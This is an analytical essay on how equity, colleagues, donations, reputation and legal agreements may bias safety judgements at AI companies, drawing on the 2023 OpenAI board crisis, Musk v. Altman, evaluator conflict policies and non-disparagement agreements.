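On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman lost his board seat the same day and resigned from the company within hours. By Sunday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. On Monday, staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed when Fortune (2023) reported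 on it, and nearly all employees eventually signed. Altman was back by Tuesday night.

Many of the signers had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of staff equity that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Staff held this equity as "profit participation units", which are rights to part of the company's future profits. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that each key employee's units were worth at least $10 million.

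The sale's prospects fell when Altman was fired and recovered when he returned. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. Fortune called the deal "as good as dead" without him. After his return, The Information reported that it was back on track, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock. Even if current staff had sold all of that stock, they would have received an average of only about $1.4 million each, but everyone with units could also use the price to estimate what their remaining units might be worth.

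An employee who cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to sign. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had been motivated solely by their financial stakes. A former employee who had signed called this a lie, and recalled many conversations among staff about how the dismissal would affect the sale. The lawyers were denying that money was the only motive, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The former employee also said that many colleagues didn't trust Altman but thought they had to choose between signing and letting the company die.

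Employees also had other reasons to sign. Some were loyal to Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Others may have been angry at the board, which had removed a successful chief executive and barely explained why. According to PYMNTS, the signers complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. Four days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody knew the reason. Employees may also have signed because their colleagues were signing.

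Fear that the company would collapse is harder to separate from financial motives. A collapse would have destroyed the value of employees' units, but also their jobs, their research and, for those who believed in it, OpenAI's mission. An employee could have feared losing all of these without knowing which mattered most.

Almost everyone signed, so there are too few non-signers to reveal much about whether people with fewer units were less likely to sign. The signers must have included recent hires who owned little, which suggests that large personal holdings weren't necessary. But those holdings may still have influenced the people who had them, and early staff with a lot to lose may have persuaded the rest.

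Microsoft's offer further complicates the financial explanation. On Tuesday, Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match the compensation of OpenAI staff who joined, according to Newsio (2023). OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, according to Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Anyone who fully trusted Scott's promise would have had less financial reason to care whether OpenAI survived. But most staff had signed before he made it. They also seem to have had little wish to move to Microsoft, partly because they expected to lose money, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Threatening to leave was probably the best way to protect their units, so we can infer little from the threat about how much they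 were prepared to give up.

The clearest evidence against a purely financial account comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. He owned about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to Heath (2026), which gave him a strong financial reason to leave Altman in place. By Monday, however, he had said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and had signed the letter.

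Defenders and critics of equity can both cite this case. A $4 billion stake didn't stop Sutskever from voting to remove Altman, but he changed his mind once the company, and with it the stake, was in danger. His colleagues were also about to leave, which would have been a reason to reconsider even for someone with no shares. And if he thought on the Friday that OpenAI would carry on much as before under a new chief executive, he wasn't knowingly risking $4 billion.

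The board gave no specific safety reason for dismissing Altman, so staff who signed the letter weren't judging whether a model was safe. They weren't necessarily choosing money over safety, or even aware of a conflict between the two.

### What Musk v. Altman revealed

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it roughly $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of seeking to enrich themselves by abandoning the non-profit's mission, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Months before the trial began on 28 April 2026, court filings in the case made public some of Brockman's private journal, a rare record of what a leader was thinking about money before a decision was made.

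In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company. Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). In a deposition excerpted by TechYes (2026), Brockman confirmed that the possibility of reaching $1 billion had been a motivation.

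Brockman's journal shows that he considered money, so we don't have to infer this from his shareholding. But he also gives another reason in the entry for rejecting Musk's terms. According to Brockman's testimony in Lopatto's trial notes (2026), Musk wanted unilateral control, and a lot of equity to help pay for a city on Mars. Someone with no interest in becoming rich might have refused that too, so the journal doesn't show that Brockman would have decided differently if money hadn't been a consideration.

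Brockman also wrote in the journal that converting OpenAI to a for-profit without Musk's knowledge would be "pretty morally bankrupt". According to The Indian Express, he testified that he had meant it would be hard to look at himself in the mirror, but that the change would still serve OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had already objected, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that Musk had cherry-picked the entries and that they read very differently in context. Such caution is reasonable with any private journal, because people often write down thoughts they later reject. It applies less to the deposition, in which Brockman was answering a direct question about his motives.

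Musk's lawyers also asked about Brockman's financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake in Altman's family office, a private firm that manages a rich person's investments. The stake was worth $10 million at the time. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk that Brockman would "have a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When asked at trial whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

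This arrangement could matter more for oversight than ordinary equity does. Shares in OpenAI give a director a reason to want the company to succeed, while a stake in the chief executive's own investments gives the director a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive. Brockman sat on the board that had the power to dismiss Altman. But the two had worked closely together for years, so loyalty or a sincere belief that the board was wrong could explain Brockman's resignation in November 2023 just as well as the financial tie.

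Brockman had a more familiar kind of conflict when he urged OpenAI to buy or merge with Cerebras, a chip maker in which he owned shares. When Musk's lawyers asked whether that was a conflict of interest, Brockman said he had told colleagues about the investment, though not Musk directly. Disclosure lets colleagues discount someone's advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice was good. To judge whether the shares influenced Brockman, one would want to know how OpenAI's staff compared Cerebras with other suppliers, and whether people without shares reached the same conclusion. The same questions apply to his stake in Helion.

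Brockman also testified that he had once planned to give $100,000 to OpenAI's non-profit but never did. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he hadn't donated most of his fortune to the non-profit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Keeping the money doesn't show that it influenced Brockman's earlier decisions, though Molo's question was a fair one about generosity.

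Musk expected equity in the proposed for-profit to reflect his position as OpenAI's largest donor, and he now has a competing AI business. If Brockman's $30 billion is a reason to discount his account, these interests are a reason to be wary of Musk's. The journal entries and emails are more useful than either man's testimony because they date from years before the lawsuit, although lawyers chose which ones to present.

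The nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding that he had sued after the legal time limit, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to Musk, or whether the prospect of wealth had influenced them. Even a ruling on the substance would have concerned OpenAI's duties to a donor and its non-profit mission, and might not have addressed whether equity affected its decisions on the safety of particular models.

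### A chief executive without equity

Altman had neither direct equity nor profit units in OpenAI in 2023, and Siegler notes that he apparently still has none. This allows a rough test. If executives' own shares were the main reason that AI companies put commercial goals ahead of caution, OpenAI should be noticeably more cautious than companies whose chief executives own shares.

OpenAI nevertheless faced strong commercial pressure under Altman. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, he told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha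 McCauley, found out from social media. Altman has described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months. These details come from the documents GeekWire reviewed, which Musk's side had selected to support its case.

Anthropic, whose founders own billions of dollars of its shares, has faced similar criticism. Carlsmith's post discusses several complaints, including that Anthropic helped push AI forward after giving some early investors the impression that it wouldn't, that it weakened parts of its published safety policy, and that it had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since stopped using. OpenAI also used non-disparagement agreements, though its chief executive owned no direct equity.

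The comparison suggests that a chief executive can feel commercial pressure without owning shares. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing has to satisfy investors, no matter who runs it or how that person is paid. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's money whether or not Altman held equity.

But Altman is a poor example of a leader with no financial stake. He has large investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, and most of his senior colleagues own equity. He may also once have expected to own equity himself. In August 2017 he discussed splitting the equity in the proposed for-profit equally between himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Lopatto. Running OpenAI also gives him power and fame, which could influence him as much as shares would. And because the comparison covers only two companies, any difference in their behaviour could come from their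 histories, products or investors instead.

Having no equity in OpenAI has not protected Altman from suspicion, since Musk accused him of self-enrichment anyway. To know whether money affects a leader, outsiders have to look at all of that person's holdings, because a statement that someone has no equity in their own company can leave out most of them.

### Data that could isolate the effect

None of these cases includes a comparison with someone in the same position who had less at stake. People with equity usually also have a job at the company, colleagues there, inside knowledge and a belief that the company is worth joining, and any of these could lead to the same decision. The cases are also unusual, and became public because of a crisis, a lawsuit or a candid blog post. An evaluator who interprets an unclear test result in the company's favour leaves no public record of having done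 so.

AI companies could get much better evidence on whether equity affects judgment, because they already know how much each employee owns. They could ask staff to read the same file of test results and privately estimate the chance that a model would cause serious harm. They could then compare the answers of people who joined just before and just after a jump in the exercise price, since two people hired a month apart for the same job may have similar experience but very different amounts to lose. Comparing answers with holdings across all staff would be a poor test, because people with more equity have usually been there longer.

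Anthropic's donation match allows another comparison, because its terms became less generous for people hired from 17 May 2024. With the same number of vested shares, someone hired just before that date can send four times as many to charity as someone hired just after it. If a charitable stake biases people, the earlier group should judge risks more favourably on average. The comparison would be less convincing if Anthropic announced the change in advance, since people who cared most about donating might have hurried to join.

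These studies would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between the groups' average risk estimates, at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. Few companies have that many safety evaluators, so most would have to include other technical staff.

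Researchers could use share sales to study the same people over time. Anthropic's staff can sell more of their holdings once the company reports its 2026 results, so a researcher could ask them to assess similar cases before and after that date, and see whether those who sold a lot became more worried than those who didn't. However, someone who has become pessimistic about the company may sell for that reason.

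Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, but not all at once. If OpenAI kept a record of the order, it could also check whether people with more units signed sooner than colleagues who had similar jobs and had been there as long.

All these comparisons would miss a bias that everyone at the company shares. If Thomas is right that employees care about the fate of each other's donations, an evaluator with few shares might be nearly as biased as one with many. To look for a shared bias, the company could give the same file to qualified outsiders with no stake in the company, though they would also differ from staff in what they know and whom they work with. The cleanest test of the effect of personal equity would be to offer newly hired evaluators pay packages of equal value, choose at random who gets cash and who gets shares, and compare their judgements a year later.

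## How much do reputation, colleagues and donors matter?

Some people inside AI companies think the argument about equity focuses on the wrong incentive. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who doubted that shares had affected any decision, wrote that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does. Thomas guessed that a choice like whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much. Thomas listed pressures including friends, a stable high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings, and the wish to stay among people with inside knowledge.

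Nobody has measured any of this, so "ten times" is a guess. But several people who worked at the companies have described the pressures in detail, and METR, an evaluator that takes no money from the companies, has admitted in print to facing one of them.

### Agreement among colleagues

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, when it had about forty people. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that by November he already doubted the company's approach to making AI safe. He set his doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership took criticism well. In December he still felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments and concluded that he needed better ones. It was a friend from outside the company who told him he was obviously unhappy.

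Greed plays little part in Vendrov's account. When the office served all-you-can-eat sushi one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that they weren't there to get rich and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov was writing from memory more than three years later, and he warns that he was one junior employee during a short period. His doubts concerned the company's whole direction rather than the safety of a particular model, but an evaluator could defer to more persuasive colleagues in the same way.

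Deferring to colleagues is often sensible. If forty clever people disagree with you, and they reached their opinions separately, you are probably wrong. But Anthropic's early staff didn't reach their opinions separately. Most of them presumably joined because they already found its strategy convincing, and then they talked to each other every day.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, describes how colleagues can talk themselves into taking risks. He argues that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might make the company fall behind. According to 杨's Chinese summary of the letter, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*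 (2026), he also found shared biases harder to see among clever, well-meaning people. He thinks people at Anthropic will more readily see OpenAI's decision to publish data on how well its models learn, for example, as a competitive move than as a sincere attempt to cooperate.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, similarly told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. But he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

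Zarkesh was surprised by how much his perspective shifted after he left. People who leave usually keep their vested shares. If he did too, losing his colleagues probably explains the shift better than a change in his finances. This is weak evidence, though, because he had reservations before he left, and afterwards he had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, groups that have their own shared opinions.

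### The wish to sound sensible

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that many people in AI policy say much less than they believe. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might start to improve itself and wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

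One dinner doesn't show that officials in general want bluntness, and Soares's experience with SB 1047 doesn't settle the question either. The California bill would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and ask for much stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped to write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that it had been too mild to be credible, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that each of them found support for what they already thought.

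His newer evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks they approached only seven national security professionals for comments, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. That supports his claim that people hide their concerns. It gives less support to the idea that bluntness works, because the officials he persuaded still would not say so publicly.

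One reply agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their beliefs, but objected to treating a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't. The listener may feel that the speaker thinks they're an idiot, and stop raising objections. Soares answered that he wanted people to name what they think the real problem is, without pretending to be certain.

### Influence and future jobs

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with Soares on a more basic question, whether staff at AI companies should say publicly that they wish everyone would stop. The researcher expected that saying so on a podcast would cost someone their permission to speak to the media, though probably not their job. The researcher worried more that senior figures would start to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them on important decisions. The researcher thought this had already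 happened to some degree after waves of safety staff left OpenAI, and advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

The fear of losing influence can change what people say, even if it doesn't change what they believe. Soares argued that if researchers can't mention in passing that the situation is insane, their presence falsely reassures the public, and they would do better to leave and give that as the reason. His disagreement with those who keep quiet depends largely on whether they ever use the influence they save, since there will always be a more important decision next year to save it for. Outsiders can't easily check whether they use it, because an argument that a researcher wins inside a company usually leaves no public record.

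Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI. For a time this person was roughly indifferent about leaving, yet still feared angering people enough to be fired. Losing the salary can't have been the whole reason for the fear, so people with enough money to quit may still not speak freely.

Worries about the next job could affect outside evaluators too. Barnes has written that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff. Funders' staff also move to these companies. Joe Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic after a period elsewhere. Nothing suggests that either softened a judgement to get hired. But someone who may want to work at a company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now, and a rule against owning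 its shares doesn't remove that reason.

### Giving the shares away

A pledge to charity removes the personal gain from shares, but by the employee's own values it may raise the amount at stake.

Anthropic matches early employees' pledges three to one, so each share they pledge sends four to charity. If the price falls by 10% from the $83 listing price, an employee loses $8.30 on a share they kept, but charity loses $33.20 for each share they pledged. The fall therefore matters more to the employee after the pledge if they value a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of their own money. Pledging is better than keeping the share only above that same threshold, so people who pledge because they prefer the gift have more at stake afterwards. For later hires, with a one-to-one match, the threshold is 50 cents and the conclusion is the same.

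Taxes complicate the calculation. People may also pledge because others expect them to. Vendrov recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and adding that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer.

Thomas argued that one employee's shares hardly matter because colleagues will support the same causes anyway. This looks plausible given the size of the seven founders' pledge, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A 10% fall in the share price would cut that pledge by $11.2 billion. The evaluator from earlier, who pledged 12,500 shares and had them doubled, would lose about $207,500 from their own gift, roughly one fifty-thousandth as much. If the evaluator cares equally about every dollar, giving up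 the shares would barely change their incentives.

But the evaluator may not care about all those dollars equally. The charities hoping for Anthropic money range from GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, to Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, and few people value both equally. Extra money also tends to do less good once a cause has plenty. And most people probably feel the loss of their own gift more than a much larger loss from someone else's. I think Thomas's argument better describes what a perfectly consistent altruist would care about than what sways a real person reading an unclear test result.

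If Thomas is right, though, the problem extends well beyond Anthropic's staff. An evaluator at METR who supports the same causes also has a reason to hope the share price holds up, even without owning shares or receiving a donation, and no conflict-of-interest policy could remove that reason.

Altruistic donors have a reason for caution that greedy shareholders lack. Someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail by their own standards if their company caused one, however much it gave to charity. But Zarkesh's letter suggests why this might not restrain them much. If they believe that keeping Anthropic ahead is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, both the donations and the fear of disaster become reasons to release the model.

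### Organisations that expect the money

The founders' pledge is about 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed to all its causes since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, so for now charities are mostly reacting to money they expect. In July, for example, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator and grant-maker, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding later.

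Some of the money will probably go to organisations that assess Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The new version requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A reviewer could therefore own no shares in Anthropic but depend on donations from people who do.

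Donors can reshape the field without asking for anything in return. Suppose one non-profit designs safety tests that AI companies can use, and another campaigns for a halt to AI development. AI company employees who give to whichever seems more useful will mostly choose the first, because those who favoured the second probably wouldn't work at an AI company. In a few years the first will have far more staff and publications, though neither non-profit has changed its positions.

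Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have decided that PauseAI's methods don't work, and a rejected applicant isn't well placed to know which reason is true. Another critic has proposed a better test by predicting that within five years Anthropic stock will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and that groups calling for binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. The critic admitted having no figures for the current percentages, which someone would need to collect before testing the prediction.

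Coefficient's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reports that, according to a spokesperson, they moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Like an employee's pledge, this removes the private gain, but the amount available for charity presumably still depends on Anthropic's share price.

### The evaluators' safeguards

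METR has tightened its donation rules as the sums have grown. Barnes once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the money made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 it was refusing money from the companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR now says it can't accept any donation made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company.

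Some AI wealth may still reach METR indirectly. Its supporters include Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, and Transformer expects Longview to receive donations from Anthropic staff. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants from Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor. Tallinn has described his approach as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, though cryptocurrency prices have also affected his giving.

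Access seems to be a harder problem for METR than donations. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies affected both the project's design and smaller judgement calls. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

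METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim you can't defend is normally good practice. But it would matter a lot if flattering claims didn't have to meet the same standard. The report is the best documentary support for Thomas's view, because it describes professional relationships influencing an evaluator that takes no money from the companies. It doesn't show that these relationships have more influence than owning shares would.

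Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, charges the companies for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as any separate grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't help evaluate it. These rules remove the most direct incentives, but Moore's auditors became more lenient merely from reading that the company had hired them. Apollo also has a commercial reason to want its clients to come back.

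Other organisations' policies on money from AI companies and their staff vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts work from AI companies and publishes a list of clients, which includes xAI for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic for a small pilot in 2024. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy in March 2026 on donations from the companies' staff. Transformer's publisher refuses such donations, but its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.

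### What critics can gain

People who warn about AI can benefit from alarm. Soares ended his essay on courage by asking readers to pre-order his book, because early orders could put it on the best-seller lists and bring the subject national attention. He had a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected him, because the essay argued that blunt warnings work and the book was a blunt warning. He handled this better than most people do, by listing who had ignored or declined his requests for endorsements.

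Critics can also gain an audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma writes that he hadn't expected the podcast and news invitations that followed his resignation letter. Unexpected attention can't have motivated a critic's first statement, but it could affect the second, since a calmer message would probably attract fewer invitations.

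Coxon also still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios. A warning about Anthropic alone might raise the value of those shares. But on the day Anthropic listed, he joined more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Such a ban would presumably restrict OpenAI too.

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, "MisAnthropic", accusing Anthropic of abandoning its safety commitments. The timing brought publicity, but this was also when investors most needed to hear any valid criticism. Supporters included Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI, an Anthropic competitor, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. They disagreed about how fast AI should advance, so a shared ideology doesn't easily explain why they all signed.

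Critics also have like-minded colleagues. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and would probably be in more demand if people trusted those companies less. Adler said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). But someone with his background will mostly know people who are worried, just as Vendrov's colleagues had mostly chosen Anthropic.

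Critics, like Moore's flat-fee agents, can be biased even with no money at stake, so asking whether others can check their claims is more useful than adding up what they might gain. The Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic dropped a promise to unilaterally pause development is easy to test by comparing the old and new policies, so the Center's incentives hardly matter. Adler's claim about which company is most likely to kill everyone is a judgement about an uncertain future, so his incentives and his friends matter about as much as an employee's would.

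### Can money and social pressure be separated?

Shares, colleagues, status and access usually all come from the same employer, so someone who resigns loses much of this at once. Even an attempt to screen out greed can add social pressure. Fortune reports that Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question may identify people who care more about the mission than the money, but it also shows every applicant which attitude the company approves of. An employee who later says that money doesn't affect their judgement may be right, or may just be saying what people there have learned to say.

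The influence of money can sometimes be separated from that of colleagues. A person who leaves a company with vested shares they can't yet sell keeps a financial stake but loses their colleagues, while someone who sells most of their shares and stays does the opposite. Comparing the two groups' judgements could help show which influence matters more, although people who leave were probably more worried to begin with.

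For some people, selling shares would do little to reduce a conflict of interest. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When he was leaving Open Philanthropy, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) why there was no immediate plan for her to sell or donate all her equity. It was her decision, and the shares carried voting rights that could affect how the company is governed. He also didn't think giving up the equity would do much about his conflict of interest, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no". His new job gave him no authority over grants.

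## How does the risk of being sued affect safety decisions?

Selling shares and leaving a company doesn't cancel the contracts an employee signed there. Our evaluator could leave Anthropic with no equity and still be sued for describing what they saw. Anthropic could be sued too, but mostly for harming users or hiding facts from investors, so fear of a lawsuit can affect the evaluator and the company quite differently.

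### What employees promise not to say

Almost everyone at an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement. It covers information such as test results, model designs and release plans, and it usually outlasts the job.

Trade-secret law gives the company a second way to sue. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under US federal law, someone who wrongly discloses one may have to pay damages, plus a penalty of up to twice that amount if the disclosure was wilful and malicious. The law makes an exception for people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Our evaluator could use the exception to report that the company had lied to a regulator about its tests. The exception wouldn't cover telling a journalist the same thing,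 or telling an official about a model that is dangerous but legal.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts opinions as well as secrets. Someone who has signed one can't call the company careless, even if all the evidence is already public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers barred signers from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, according to the passage Willison quotes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign.

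OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, according to a second Vox report excerpted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. One former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could lose the chance to sell it. Tender offers were almost the only way to sell OpenAI shares at the time, so he might have kept equity he couldn't sell.

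Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it but should have. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he did know. A chief executive may sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. In a later court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported.

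On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. According to NBC Los Angeles, it dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing clauses, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released a majority of past employees. Senior people are probably more likely to negotiate mutual promises when they leave, so some of those who knew most may have stayed bound.

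OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity, but we can't infer from that how many people the clause silenced, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Barnes learned only later that her agreement was probably unenforceable, and someone with seven days and no lawyer would have had trouble finding that out. No one has reported that Anthropic's former non-disparagement agreements threatened vested shares.

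### What happens to whistleblowers

Employees uncovered 19% of the frauds at large US companies studied in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), compared with 16% for industry regulators and 14% for the media. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their job.

A broader survey found much less retaliation. According to figures quoted by the CFA Institute, 45% of US workers in 2011 said they had seen wrongdoing at work. Of these, 65% reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation. But the 82% had helped to expose major frauds under their own names, while most of the workers who reported wrongdoing in the survey had probably raised something smaller with a manager. An evaluator who publicly accused an AI company of hiding a dangerous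 result would be more like the people who exposed frauds.

In the same survey, 46% of those who kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason. The figures imply that out of 1,000 workers, about 64 reported wrongdoing and suffered for it, and about 72 stayed silent at least partly because they were afraid.

Money can offset some of the risk of speaking out. In the 2009 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that monetary rewards and access to information made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle, while reputation was generally a weak incentive. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds there, but only 14% in other industries. An evaluator who reveals that a model is unsafe has no comparable reward, and could lose their unvested shares if the company fired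 them.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. This works reasonably well for fraud but badly for AI, because it is often legal for a company to release a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was too poorly protected against foreign spies. He says OpenAI gave him an official warning for the memo, and later told him it was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking, and has denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, weak security is usually not a crime, so a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking might not have helped him.

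In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk. The four signers still at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. The letter also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed.

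Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the last request was a serious mistake. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that some of AI companies' secrets are dangerous in themselves. He wrote that companies had tolerated a lot of public worry about AI because they could trust staff with confidential information. Without that trust, product teams might stop inviting safety researchers to meetings. His objection is much stronger against disclosure to the public than against disclosure to a regulator, who can keep a secret.

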